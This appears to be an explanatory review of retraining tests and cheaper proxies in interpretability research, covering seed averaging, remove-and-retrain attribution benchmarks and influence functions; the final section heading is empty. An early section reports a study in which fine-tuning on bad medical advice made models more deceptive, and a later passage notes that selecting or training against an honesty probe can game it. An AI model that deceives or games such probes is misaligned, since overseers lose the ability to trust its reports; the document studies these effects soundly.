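# Retraining tests and their cheaper proxies in interpretability and alignment evaluation

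## What a retraining test measures and what it costs

In a retraining test, researchers train a machine-learning model again with one thing changed and compare the result with the original. They may change the training data, the width of the network (the number of units in each layer) or the seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data). Interpretability looks for explanations of a model's behaviour in its internal workings, and alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intended. Both fields mostly study finished models, but they also make claims about causes in training. Testing those claims by retraining is expensive, so researchers often use a proxy, a cheaper measurement on a model that already exists.

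Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot, continuing the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand customer-service dialogues, and some documents containing bad medical advice slip into the set. To find out whether those documents made the model less honest, the company would have to compare the model's rate of dishonest answers with the rate it would have had without them. The company can measure the first rate by testing the tuned model, but it has no model trained without the documents on which to measure the second. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) connects this gap to what statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe the same case both with and without the treatment.

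The obvious remedy is to train the missing model. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two open models on ordinary instructions mixed with varying shares of bad medical advice. They also fine-tuned a control model on the ordinary instructions alone, and measured how often each model's final answer contradicted its own reasoning.

| Fine-tuning data | Deception rate, Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Deception rate, Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
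|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.94 | 21.67 |
| Ordinary instructions only (control) | 25.70 | 18.89 |
| 2% bad advice | – | 22.78 |
| 5% | 21.11 | 25.00 |
| 10% | 25.99 | 26.11 |
| 20% | 23.46 | 26.26 |
| 30% | 30.56 | – |
| 50% | 26.70 | – |

Fine-tuning on harmless data, the control, lowered Qwen's deception rate by almost three points, so a comparison with the original model would have understated the effect of the bad advice. Qwen's rate then rose steadily with the share of bad advice. Llama's rate was lower than the control's at 5% bad advice, peaked at 30%, and fell again at 50%. Hu and colleagues conclude that Llama needs about 30% bad advice before it becomes clearly more deceptive, but one peak is weak evidence for that threshold. The percentages fit a test of roughly 180 questions, which would make the rise from the control to the peak a difference of about nine answers.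 With only one figure per mixture, we also can't tell how much another seed would have changed the result. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) states the general finding more strongly, saying that 1–5% of bad samples is enough to cause substantial dishonesty. Qwen's results fit that statement much better than Llama's, although Llama's score on a separate honesty test did fall by 8% with only 1% bad advice.

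### The average over seeds

A usable answer needs a quantity that does not hang on the luck of one run. Write A(S, r) for the model that training produces from data S with seed r, and m for a measurement on a model, such as its deception rate. The target of a retraining test is then

F(S) = E_r [ m(A(S, r)) ],

the average of the measurement over seeds. The effect of adding documents D to the data is the difference F(S + D) − F(S). To estimate it, researchers train several models on each dataset and subtract one average from the other. A common definition of memorisation, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates, has the same form. It takes the average accuracy on a text among models that saw the text in training and subtracts the average among models that did not.

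To see why averaging over seeds matters, suppose the deception rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points, which is nearly as large as Llama's rise of 4.9. Averaging ten seeds on each side reduces this to about 1.3 points.

Using the same seed for both models in a comparison also helps, because part of the random variation affects both and cancels in the subtraction. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) describes statistical methods for both paired and unpaired comparisons. Its method repeatedly redraws the seeds and test questions at random from those available, so the spread of the resulting estimates reflects both sources of error.

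The definition extends to width if F(S, w) is the average for networks of width w. The effect of widening is then F(S, w′) − F(S, w). Pairing mostly fails here, because networks of different widths have weight matrices of different shapes and cannot start from the same weights. Sellam and colleagues treat comparisons across architectures as unpaired and assume that the errors on the two sides are uncorrelated, which is cautious unless the correlation is negative. Because F averages over seeds, questions about the seed itself need a different quantity, the spread of m(A(S, r)) around F(S) with the data held fixed.

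That scatter can also depend on the data, and F doesn't capture this dependence. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. In a small regression task, they found a training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made predictions differ sharply between runs. Someone worried about a rare bad outcome, say in one seed out of twenty, would care about such a point even though it barely shows up in F.

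### One model or a training procedure

F(S) describes a training recipe, made up of data, architecture and training settings, rather than any particular model the recipe has produced. Sellam and colleagues drew this distinction for BERT, a Google language model that thousands of papers had studied, mostly through a single released copy. They trained 25 new copies that differed from one another only in initial weights and data order. The released copy scored above all 25 on recognising duplicate questions and below all 25 on reading comprehension. Small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this, but a paper that generalised from the released copy to "BERT" would still have been wrong about the recipe on both tasks.

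Retraining answers questions about procedures directly. Questions about one model are harder, and they are often the ones people have: the company wants to know what the documents did to the chatbot it has deployed. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make the difficulty exact. Let f be the measured output of a retrained model and f̂ a prediction of it from the training data. Then

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

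A better prediction can reduce the first term to zero, but no knowledge of the data reduces the second, which comes from the seed. They therefore hold the initial weights and the data order fixed, which makes training deterministic and Var(f) zero. The experiment then tests what this particular run would have produced from other data.

Repeating a training run with only one document removed requires the original seed and software, which usually only the developer has. The researcher also needs a convention for handling the gap this leaves in one batch of training examples. They can either leave the gap or move every later document forward, which changes the rest of the run.

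Lesci and colleagues estimate memorisation in a single model without retraining it. Using copies of the model saved during training, they measure how much its performance on a batch of text improves once it has trained on that batch, then subtract the improvement on held-out text over the same period. The difference measures memorisation only if performance on both sets of text would have improved equally had the model not trained on the batch. Nobody can check this assumption directly for the batch in question. The estimate is also an average over batches and cannot isolate the memorisation of one document.

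Many claims in interpretability can be tested without retraining. To find out what a component does in a given model, a researcher can run the model twice on the same inputs, once normally and once with the component's output set to zero, and compare the answers. This test is also counterfactual, but it changes the model's computation rather than its training. Retraining becomes relevant for the broader claim that models trained this way rely on such a component, because training with another seed might have spread the same function over other parts of the network.

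### Counting the runs

The compute needed for a retraining test is roughly the number of training runs times the compute per run. Each seed requires one run per intervention, plus one unmodified run for comparison. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) checked predictions about the removal of 50 individual training examples. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on the full data and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 runs. This was feasible because each run trained a 124-million-parameter model on only 1,024 short passages of text.

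Larger runs quickly increase the compute needed. Each of the 25 BERT copies took about 1,728 hours on TPUs, Google's AI chips, or four and a half days on 16 of them. At that rate, 2,550 runs would take 4.4 million chip-hours, or 31 years on the same 16 chips. BERT is small by current standards. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes retraining without each example in turn as typically infeasible, and gives this as the reason to estimate the effect from a finished model.

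The number of training runs depends heavily on how specific the question is. Testing whether a whole set of medical documents mattered takes two datasets with perhaps ten seeds each, and many laboratories can manage those twenty fine-tuning runs. Testing which of 10,000 documents mattered takes 10,001 runs per seed. Public collections of models let laboratories share some of the training. *PolyPythias* (2025), for example, provides fifty language model pretraining runs for studying variation between seeds. Such collections can't be used to measure the effect of leaving out particular data unless some of their models were trained without it.

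### What proxies measure and how they fail

Most proxies start from either activations or gradients. Activations are the values that a network computes on the way from input to output. When BERT processes a sentence, each layer represents each word as a list of 768 such values. Gradients describe how the model's error would change if its weights changed slightly. For example, a model with a single weight w might predict y as w times x. If w is 2, x is 2 and the right answer is 6, the model predicts 4 and its squared error is 4. The gradient is −8, so raising w by 0.01 lowers the error by about 0.08. A real model's gradient has one such number for every weight, and training on two examples with similar gradients changes the weights in similar ways.

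A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A researcher might collect activations for a thousand true and a thousand false statements and look for a weighted sum that is positive only for the true ones. If this works on new statements, the activations carry information about truth in an easily readable form. The probe does not show whether the model uses that information or which training data put it there.

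Researchers often compare a proxy with retraining results using rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the effects. Suppose a proxy assigns three documents the effects 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and retraining gives 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The rank correlation is 1, even though every predicted effect is at least ten times too large. If retraining had put the last two documents in the opposite order, the correlation would be 0.5.

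A good proxy can agree poorly with retraining results when those results are noisy. Removing one example from a large dataset barely shifts the distribution of trained models, so the measured effect may come mostly from differences between random seeds. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that this explains many reports that gradient-based estimates cannot predict the effect of removing a single example. In their view, the estimates may be sound, and the retraining tests need more seeds.

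Running more seeds does not remove a confounding variable, which changes the proxy but is unrelated to the cause in question. One common measure counts a text as memorised if the model can complete it from its opening words. Lesci and colleagues point out that a model may complete a short, predictable string without having trained on it, so the measure does not separate memorisation from ease of prediction. Retraining also has confounders. Li and colleagues note that deleting data while keeping the number of passes fixed also reduces the number of training steps, which alone may make a model worse.

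Some proxies measure a different quantity from the retraining test they replace. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, give an example from copyright disputes. An author wants to show that a developer trained a model on a certain text, and offers as evidence that the model predicts the text with suspiciously low error. The relevant false-alarm rate is the share of models trained without the text that would show the same low error. Since nobody can retrain the developer's model, people instead check how often the existing model shows low error on other texts it never saw. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which half of all training runs would yield low error on the author's text by chance, while other unseen texts always get high error. The substitute check then gives a false-alarm rate of zero when the true rate is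 one half. Similarity scores can also mislead, because a training example can resemble a test passage without affecting the model's performance on it. When Li and colleagues ranked training examples by how closely their activations resembled those of a test passage, the resulting predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.01 with the outputs of models retrained on random halves of the data, compared with 0.39 for the best gradient-based method.

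The remaining failure is gaming, in which a proxy's score improves but the property it stands for does not. This can happen unintentionally. A developer who saves forty versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on an honesty probe selects partly for honesty and partly for the probe's mistakes. Training directly against the probe adds to the pressure toward both.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) gave early advice on proxies. They were writing about explanations for human users, and their proxies were properties such as a model's sparsity, which researchers took as signs that people would understand it. They observed that once a proxy has been formalised, the remaining task is an optimisation problem. They considered proxies most appropriate after other evidence, such as experiments with people, had validated them,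 but also allowed them for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical. They also asked that the type of evaluation match the claim.

Retraining results are the evidence that matches claims about training, but researchers usually have enough compute to retrain only small models. Li and colleagues checked a score that takes little compute against retraining on their 124-million-parameter model, found that the two mostly agreed, and then relied on the score for models of 7 and 70 billion parameters. They could not test whether the agreement holds in a model more than 500 times larger.

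## Removing input features and retraining an image classifier

A feature attribution method scores each part of an input by its contribution to a model's output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores form a heat map over the image. If a classifier labels a photograph "tram", the heat map should highlight the pixels that led to that label. Different methods often produce very different heat maps for the same model and image, and nobody has a correct map to compare them with.

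Researchers therefore often use a deletion test. They blank the pixels that a method ranks most important and measure how far the model's accuracy or its confidence in the original label falls. A steep fall is evidence that the method ranks pixels well. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the top-ranked pixels first. With a good method, the model's confidence in the original label should rise quickly. Both tests run on the existing model and need little compute.

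The trouble is that a photograph full of grey gaps looks unlike anything in the training data. Accuracy may fall because the picture is unfamiliar, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. To separate the two causes, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a classifier and compute a heat map for every training and test image.
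2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the mean value of each colour channel. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. On each altered dataset, train five new classifiers from random initial weights, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Do the same with a random ranking of the pixels.

A method passes if removing its top-ranked pixels hurts the retrained classifiers more than removing the same number of random pixels.

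Hooker and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs. The network reached 76.68% accuracy on intact images. When they removed 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but networks trained on equally damaged images reached 63.53%. By this measure, the unfamiliarity of the images caused more than four-fifths of the original network's drop in accuracy, and lost information caused the rest.

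The comparison required a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets with five fractions of pixels, both removing the top-ranked pixels and, in a companion test, keeping them. This produced 540 altered datasets, and they trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all.

### A case with a known answer

To check the procedure, Hooker and colleagues also built artificial data for which they knew the correct ranking. Each example has 16 features:

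x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with label y = 1 if z > 0.

Here z determines the label, η is a distractor and ε is noise, all drawn anew for each example. The vectors a and d stay fixed, and only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and then deleted features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. The fitted model's accuracy fell quickly, so a completely wrong ranking did well on the deletion test. Retrained models lost no accuracy until all twelve uninformative features (75% of the total) had been deleted.

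In the formula, the distractor is about ten times as large as the signal and enters every feature. The fitted model therefore uses the twelve uninformative features to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the other four. When those twelve are deleted, the model can no longer subtract the distractor correctly and performs worse. A retrained model learns to cancel the distractor using only the four informative features.

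The deletion test was right in one sense, because this model did rely on the twelve features. But the ranking was wrong about where the data held information about the label. ROAR tests rankings against the information in the data, while people usually want a heat map to show what the model used. Much of the later dispute about ROAR comes from this difference.

### Which methods beat a random ranking

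The simplest method in the study takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Guided Backprop computes a similar quantity but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the heat maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues used two controls, the random ranking and a Sobel filter, which finds edges in an image without using the model.

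The table gives the accuracy of networks retrained after removing the top-ranked 90% of pixels. Lower figures are better. Food 101 is a collection of photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap is a collection of photographs of birds.

| Ranking | ImageNet (%) | Food 101 (%) | Birdsnap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
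| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, on gradients | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad, on gradients | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

Gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients had seemed to work in the test without retraining, but with retraining they all did worse than a random ranking, except that Guided Backprop beat it by 0.4 to 1.6 points when only 10% of pixels were removed. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better. When the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were removed from Food 101 images, accuracy after retraining was still 83.14%, less than two points below the accuracy with intact images.

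SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat the random ranking by a wide margin on all three datasets. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods scatter their deletions across the image. Since neighbouring pixels carry similar information, scattered deletions leave much of the deleted information available in nearby pixels. ROAR may therefore favour methods that mark solid regions, even where the original model used only some of the pixels in them.

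### The retrained network is a different model

Suppose a classifier recognises trams by their overhead wires, and a heat map correctly highlights the wires. If researchers remove the wires from every picture and retrain, the new network can learn to recognise trams by their shape. If it does, accuracy stays high and the correct heat map fails the test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one that produced the heat maps. They expect to detect redundant features by testing several removal levels, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. That would reveal the redundancy in the data, but not which copy the original model used. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, object that ROAR tends to explain the dataset and the family of models instead of the specific model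 being studied.

Retraining can also introduce a new clue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that tells whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A good heat map marks the object, so the deletions leave a grey patch on the same side. A retrained network can get the answer from the patch's position, so a good heat map again fails the test.

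To remedy this, Rong and colleagues fill the gaps with noisy blends of the surrounding pixels, which makes the shape of the deleted region hard to recognise. With this filling, they found that retraining no longer changed the results much, so they could skip it and save up to 99% of the compute. Their test without retraining is better founded than the original deletion test because they compared it with retraining before dropping that step.

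In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth train the classifier from the start on images with one patch missing. The classifier has therefore already seen deletions when it is tested, and the model being tested is also the model being explained. The approach still requires training and cannot assess heat maps for a finished model that saw only intact images.

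### The sign issue

Attribution scores can be negative, meaning that a pixel counts against the label being explained. ROAR removes pixels from the most positive score downwards, so the most negative pixels remain even after 90% of the image has been removed. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that these pixels explain much of the poor results of attribution methods under ROAR. They use the term "residual information" for anything useful that remains after removal, and call the part due to negative scores the "sign issue".

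In a hypothetical dataset, wings appear in 60 pictures of aeroplanes and 40 of birds, and a classifier treats wings as evidence for aeroplanes. In the aeroplane pictures the wings get positive scores, so ROAR removes them. In the bird pictures they count against "bird" and get negative scores, so ROAR leaves them in. This raises the share of birds among pictures with wings from 40% to 100%, and a retrained network can identify all 40 birds by their wings. Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this result, though the proof uses an approximation and assumes that the shared feature is more common than the class.

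A heat map can give a negative value even to a feature that supports the correct label. Classifiers usually compute a raw score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the raw scores for two birds of prey, a kite and an eagle, are equal. A feature that adds 1 to the kite's score and 2 to the eagle's lowers the kite's probability from 50% to 27%. A heat map for the probability of "kite" would therefore correctly mark the feature as negative, although it is part of the kite.

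The results of Hooker and colleagues fit this account well. On Food 101, networks trained on only the 10% of pixels with the highest SmoothGrad scores reached 83.30% accuracy, compared with 83.14% for the lowest-scoring 10% and about 68% for a random 10%. Both ends of the ranking held nearly all the information, as expected if the lowest-ranked pixels had strongly negative scores rather than being irrelevant.

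The simplest fix is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores, a variant Cai and colleagues write as |ROAR|. Hooker and colleagues had in effect already tried this by squaring the scores, which also removes the sign. Squaring moved gradients, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients from below the random ranking to slightly above it. The sign issue can therefore explain results worse than chance, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better still.

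### Keeping the important pixels instead

Cai and colleagues prefer the reverse test, KEAR ("keep and retrain"), in which researchers keep the top-ranked pixels, blank the rest and retrain. A good method preserves accuracy. Hooker and colleagues had also run this test but dismissed it because it separated the methods poorly. That was true on ImageNet, but on Birdsnap, accuracy with 10% of pixels kept ranged from 37% to 65% across methods.

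The two tests also rank methods differently. When Hooker and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients preserved an accuracy of 70.38%, against 63.60% for random pixels and 63.25% for SmoothGrad-Squared on gradients. SmoothGrad-Squared, one of the best methods under ROAR, was thus no better than chance at choosing which pixels to keep. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the two underlying ideas as separate measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain. In a redundant image, many small sets of pixels may be sufficient without any of them being necessary, so a method can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

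Cai and colleagues also reduce the computation needed. KAFT ("keep and fine-tune") continues training the original model on a fifth of the altered images. KAFT-C uses a tenth of the images and updates only the classification head, the final layer that turns the network's internal representation into class scores. Their conclusions on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, depend on the test used. In each case 10% of the pixels remain, and the original network scored 94.43% on intact images.

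| Test | Better result | Random (%) | Gradient (%) | SmoothGrad (%) | Integrated Gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Lower | 63.34 | 74.05 | 84.16 | 79.54 |
| KEAR | Higher | 63.34 | 72.58 | 83.45 | 83.86 |
| KAFT | Higher | 42.17 | 46.35 | 62.52 | 69.99 |
| KAFT-C | Higher | 19.12 | 19.81 | 23.89 | 31.57 |

Under ROAR, all three methods did worse than chance, as Hooker and colleagues had also found. Their ranking also varied between datasets. Integrated Gradients was the best on the photographs of STL10 and the worst on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Under KEAR, KAFT and KAFT-C, Integrated Gradients ranked first, SmoothGrad second and plain gradients third on all three datasets, although the lead of Integrated Gradients under KEAR on CIFAR10 was smaller than the variation between runs.

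Cai and colleagues take this order as evidence for the new tests because they expected it from theory. Wang and Wang criticise that kind of reasoning as circular, since the test is supposed to evaluate the attribution methods. The figures also give reason for caution about the keep tests. On CIFAR10 and STL10, keeping the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels from plain gradients and from SmoothGrad gave slightly higher accuracy than keeping the top-ranked 10%, so reversing those rankings would have improved their KEAR scores.

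On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues ran only the tests that update the head, and one result contradicted the theory. For a Swin Transformer, an image model with a different architecture, keeping a tenth of the pixels, chosen by Integrated Gradients, preserved 9.92% accuracy, barely above the 8.01% for random pixels. Cai and colleagues suggest that opposite effects may cancel along the path from the black image. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of zero at the point (1, 1), although changing either one would change the output. They therefore treat the test result as correct and attribute the problem to Integrated Gradients. They may be right, but without full retraining on ImageNet they could not check whether KEAR would give the same result.

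The hundredfold speedup of KAFT-C over KEAR comes from using 10% of the data for 10% of the training epochs (passes through the data). The actual speedup depends on how long the original training took. Cai and colleagues tuned the head for 10 epochs and had trained the three smaller networks for 30, 80 and 300 epochs. With 10% of the data, the speedups are therefore about 30, 80 and 300 times.

KAFT-C brings back part of the problem that ROAR was meant to solve, because the frozen layers learned from intact images and may still respond badly to pictures full of gaps. With a random 10% of ImageNet pixels left, a ResNet-50 with a retuned head reached 12.98% accuracy, much closer to the 0.5% that Hooker and colleagues measured without retraining than to the 63.53% they measured with it. Low accuracy under KAFT-C can therefore still mean that the images look strange to the network. However, freezing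 the layers keeps the test close to the model being explained, because the network cannot learn to use features it previously ignored. KAFT-C tracked KEAR well in ranking three methods on small datasets, but its accuracies do not show how much information the remaining pixels contain.

### Optimising the score directly

Deletion tests without retraining can also be gamed, for instance by choosing a replacement value that favours a particular method. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show this for a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Setting feature i to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ, which favours methods such as Integrated Gradients. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, which favours the plain gradient. With weights 3 and 1 and inputs 1 and 5, the second feature matters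 more when features are set to zero, but the first matters more when noise is added.

A more direct approach is to search for the ranking with the best score. The deletion score for an order τ of the features is

D(τ) = Σₖ f(x with the first k features in τ deleted),

where f is the model's confidence in its original label and a low total is good. The score depends only on the order of deletion, so nobody needs an attribution method to produce one. Wang and Wang divided each image into 49 patches, started from some order, and repeatedly swapped pairs of patches in search of a better score. They scored each order by deleting patches from both ends of the ranking and taking the difference between the two areas under the curves. For a ResNet-18 with zeros as the replacement, their search reached 31.69, while the best of eight attribution methods reached 16.24.

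Wang and Wang also optimised the order solely for deleting important patches first. When they reversed this order, deleting the patches ranked least important also made confidence fall rapidly. They attribute this to unfamiliar images, because the search had found small deletions that disrupt the classifier regardless of what it had relied on in the intact picture. They recommend using large patches and scoring the order from both ends, which reduce the problem. They also regard the optimised order as the explanation that the deletion score implicitly rewards, and question whether it is the one people want.

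Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) argue in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that if these curves measure faithfulness, a method should maximise them directly. They trained a network to produce rankings with good insertion curves, varying the replacement value and the number of pixels so that it could not specialise in one version of the test. It had the highest average score across four classifiers, though it came fifth on one of them. Its heat maps were also robust to small amounts of noise and changed when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. These checks make it less likely that the network scores well through a crude trick, but they do not show how the classifier arrives at its answer on a partly blanked image.

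In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised masks, which specify how much of each pixel to keep, so that the classifier would stay confident with few pixels visible. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the masks scored 0.849 on insertion, against 0.566 for the best existing method. To test whether the classifier still relied on the same features, they found the channels, or internal feature detectors, that supported its prediction on the intact image. They switched off the most important ones until its confidence had halved, then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off. The optimised masks kept 82% of their score, compared with 38% to 46% for existing methods, because they led the classifier to the same label through other channels.

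The same optimisation could even make convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier, predict a requested class from an entirely black image. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of the classes tried, using only the pattern of the mask. When Zhang and McMillan blocked changes that moved the network's activations away from their values on the intact image, the success rate fell to 0.1%. The insertion score fell to 0.590, still slightly above the scores of existing methods.

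Their evidence concerns the insertion test. On the deletion test, the unconstrained masks did worse than every existing method they tried on ImageNet. A version of the internal check for transformers also failed to separate the optimised masks from two ordinary methods. Retraining might not expose such masks either. If a mask's shape can suggest a class by itself, a network trained on masked images could learn to predict the class from the shape, as in the left-or-right example, and the mask would do well under KEAR.

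Developers can also change the classifier while keeping the attribution method the same. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) adds the insertion and deletion scores to the training objective, so the classifier learns to have heat maps that score well. Two developers using the same attribution method could then report different scores because only one of them trained their classifier this way.

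## Predicting the effect of removing training examples

Training data attribution is the task of estimating how a model's output would have changed without particular training examples. Retraining without those examples measures this directly, because the new model has never trained on them. In deletion tests on pixels, by contrast, retraining measured something slightly different from what people wanted to know. Leaving out each training example in turn takes too many runs, so researchers compute an influence score for every example from one or a few finished models, and retrain only to check the scores.

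### Deriving the influence function

Most of these scores descend from the influence function, which uses calculus to estimate the effect of deleting one example. Write ℓ(z, θ) for the loss (the error) of a model with weights θ on example z. Training on N examples looks for the weights that minimise the average loss

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(zᵢ, θ).

The derivation has five steps.

1. Give example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ). Setting ε to −1/N cancels z's own term in the average, which amounts to deleting z.
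2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇L(θ) + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0.
3. As ε changes, the weights must move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives H (dθ/dε) + g_z = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_z. Here g_z is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move.
4. Multiply by ε = −1/N. Deleting z moves the weights by about (1/N) H⁻¹ g_z.
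5. Multiply this movement by the gradient g_t of the loss on a test example t. The loss on t then changes by about (1/N) g_tᵀ H⁻¹ g_z.

A positive result means that deleting z would make the model worse on t.

A model with one weight, θ, shows how accurate the approximation is. Suppose θ is fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with loss ½(θ − x)² for each number x. The best θ is their average, 3. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the formula predicts that deleting the 6 moves θ by −3/3 = −1, to 2. The true new average is 1.5. The prediction is off because the formula is accurate only for small changes to the data, and this deletion removes a third of it. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted movement would be only 0.1% too small.

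Neural networks satisfy the derivation's assumptions less well. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, and a second run can end up with very different weights. The Hessian is also enormous. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 124 million weights, so its Hessian has about 15 quadrillion entries, which makes it impractical to store, let alone invert.

### What the cheaper versions leave out

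The crudest approximation drops the Hessian and keeps the dot product g_t · g_z, which measures how similar the two gradients are. TracIn uses the same dot product but derives it from the effect of individual training steps. One step on z with learning rate η lowers the loss on t by about η (g_t · g_z), so TracIn adds up these products over copies of the model saved during training. This accounts for the path of training but ignores how later steps can amplify or undo the effect of an earlier one.

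Dropping the Hessian matters because training examples overlap. If thousands of passages push the weights in the same direction, deleting one of them changes little. The inverse Hessian accounts for this by shrinking the shared direction, which a plain dot product counts in full. Most practical methods therefore approximate the Hessian by GᵀG + δI, where each row of G is the gradient of one training example and the small constant δ keeps the matrix invertible. This approximation requires only first derivatives, but the matrix is as large as the Hessian.

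TRAK makes the matrix smaller by shortening the gradients. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which roughly preserves dot products, and does the rest of the calculation with the shorter vectors. For GPT-2 small, this projection might shorten each gradient from 124 million numbers to 2,048, leaving a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix that is easy to invert. The projection loses detail, and TRAK removes some of the resulting noise by averaging over several trained models.

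EK-FAC uses full gradients but approximates the Hessian. It ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of the Hessian with two small matrices, one from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has 5.6 trillion entries, while the two small matrices together have 10 million. EK-FAC also corrects how strongly the approximation scales each direction. It has to recompute the gradients of all training examples for every new batch of test questions, which is slow.

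### The linear datamodeling score

The usual test of influence scores is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which checks predictions about random subsets of the training data.

1. Draw M random subsets S₁, …, S_M, each usually half of the training data.
2. Train R models on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on a test example q. Call this average f̄_q(S_m).
3. Predict the output by adding up the influence scores τᵢ(q) of the examples in the subset.
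4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and averages across the M subsets, and average it over the Q test examples.

As a formula,

LDS = (1/Q) Σ_q Spearman_m ( Σ_{i ∈ S_m} τᵢ(q), f̄_q(S_m) ),

where Spearman_m is the rank correlation over the subsets.

Li and colleagues trained 500 copies of GPT-2 small, using five seeds for each of 100 subsets, each half of a collection of Wikipedia articles. They tested several methods on 487 passages. LoGRA, which is related to TRAK, projects the gradients layer by layer. Li and colleagues' own method, LoRIF, also compresses the stored gradients.

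| Method | LDS | Storage (GiB) | Time for 487 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of activations | 0.010 | 0.3 | 0.15 seconds |
| Gradient dot product | 0.058 | 575 | 210 seconds |
| LoGRA, short gradients | 0.137 | 36 | 16 seconds |
| LoGRA, long gradients | 0.312 | 575 | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF | 0.343 | 511 | 287 seconds |
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 | 20 hours |

The dot product and the second version of LoGRA use gradients of the same length, so the approximate Hessian accounts for the rise in score from 0.058 to 0.312. Shortening the gradients to a sixteenth of that length lowers LoGRA's score by more than half. The Hessian approximation and the shortening of gradients both affect the score a great deal here. Even EK-FAC agrees only moderately with retraining.

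An example's effect also depends on the training steps that follow it. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the LDS to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. On two simulated robots, TracIn reached 0.055, which was hardly distinguishable from random scores, and 0.138. A method that followed each example's effect through later updates reached 0.192 and 0.218. In reinforcement learning, removing an attempt also changes which attempts the model makes afterwards. Leaving this out barely changed the scores, but the test covered only two rounds of training, so the omission could still matter over a long run.

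### Removing one example at a time

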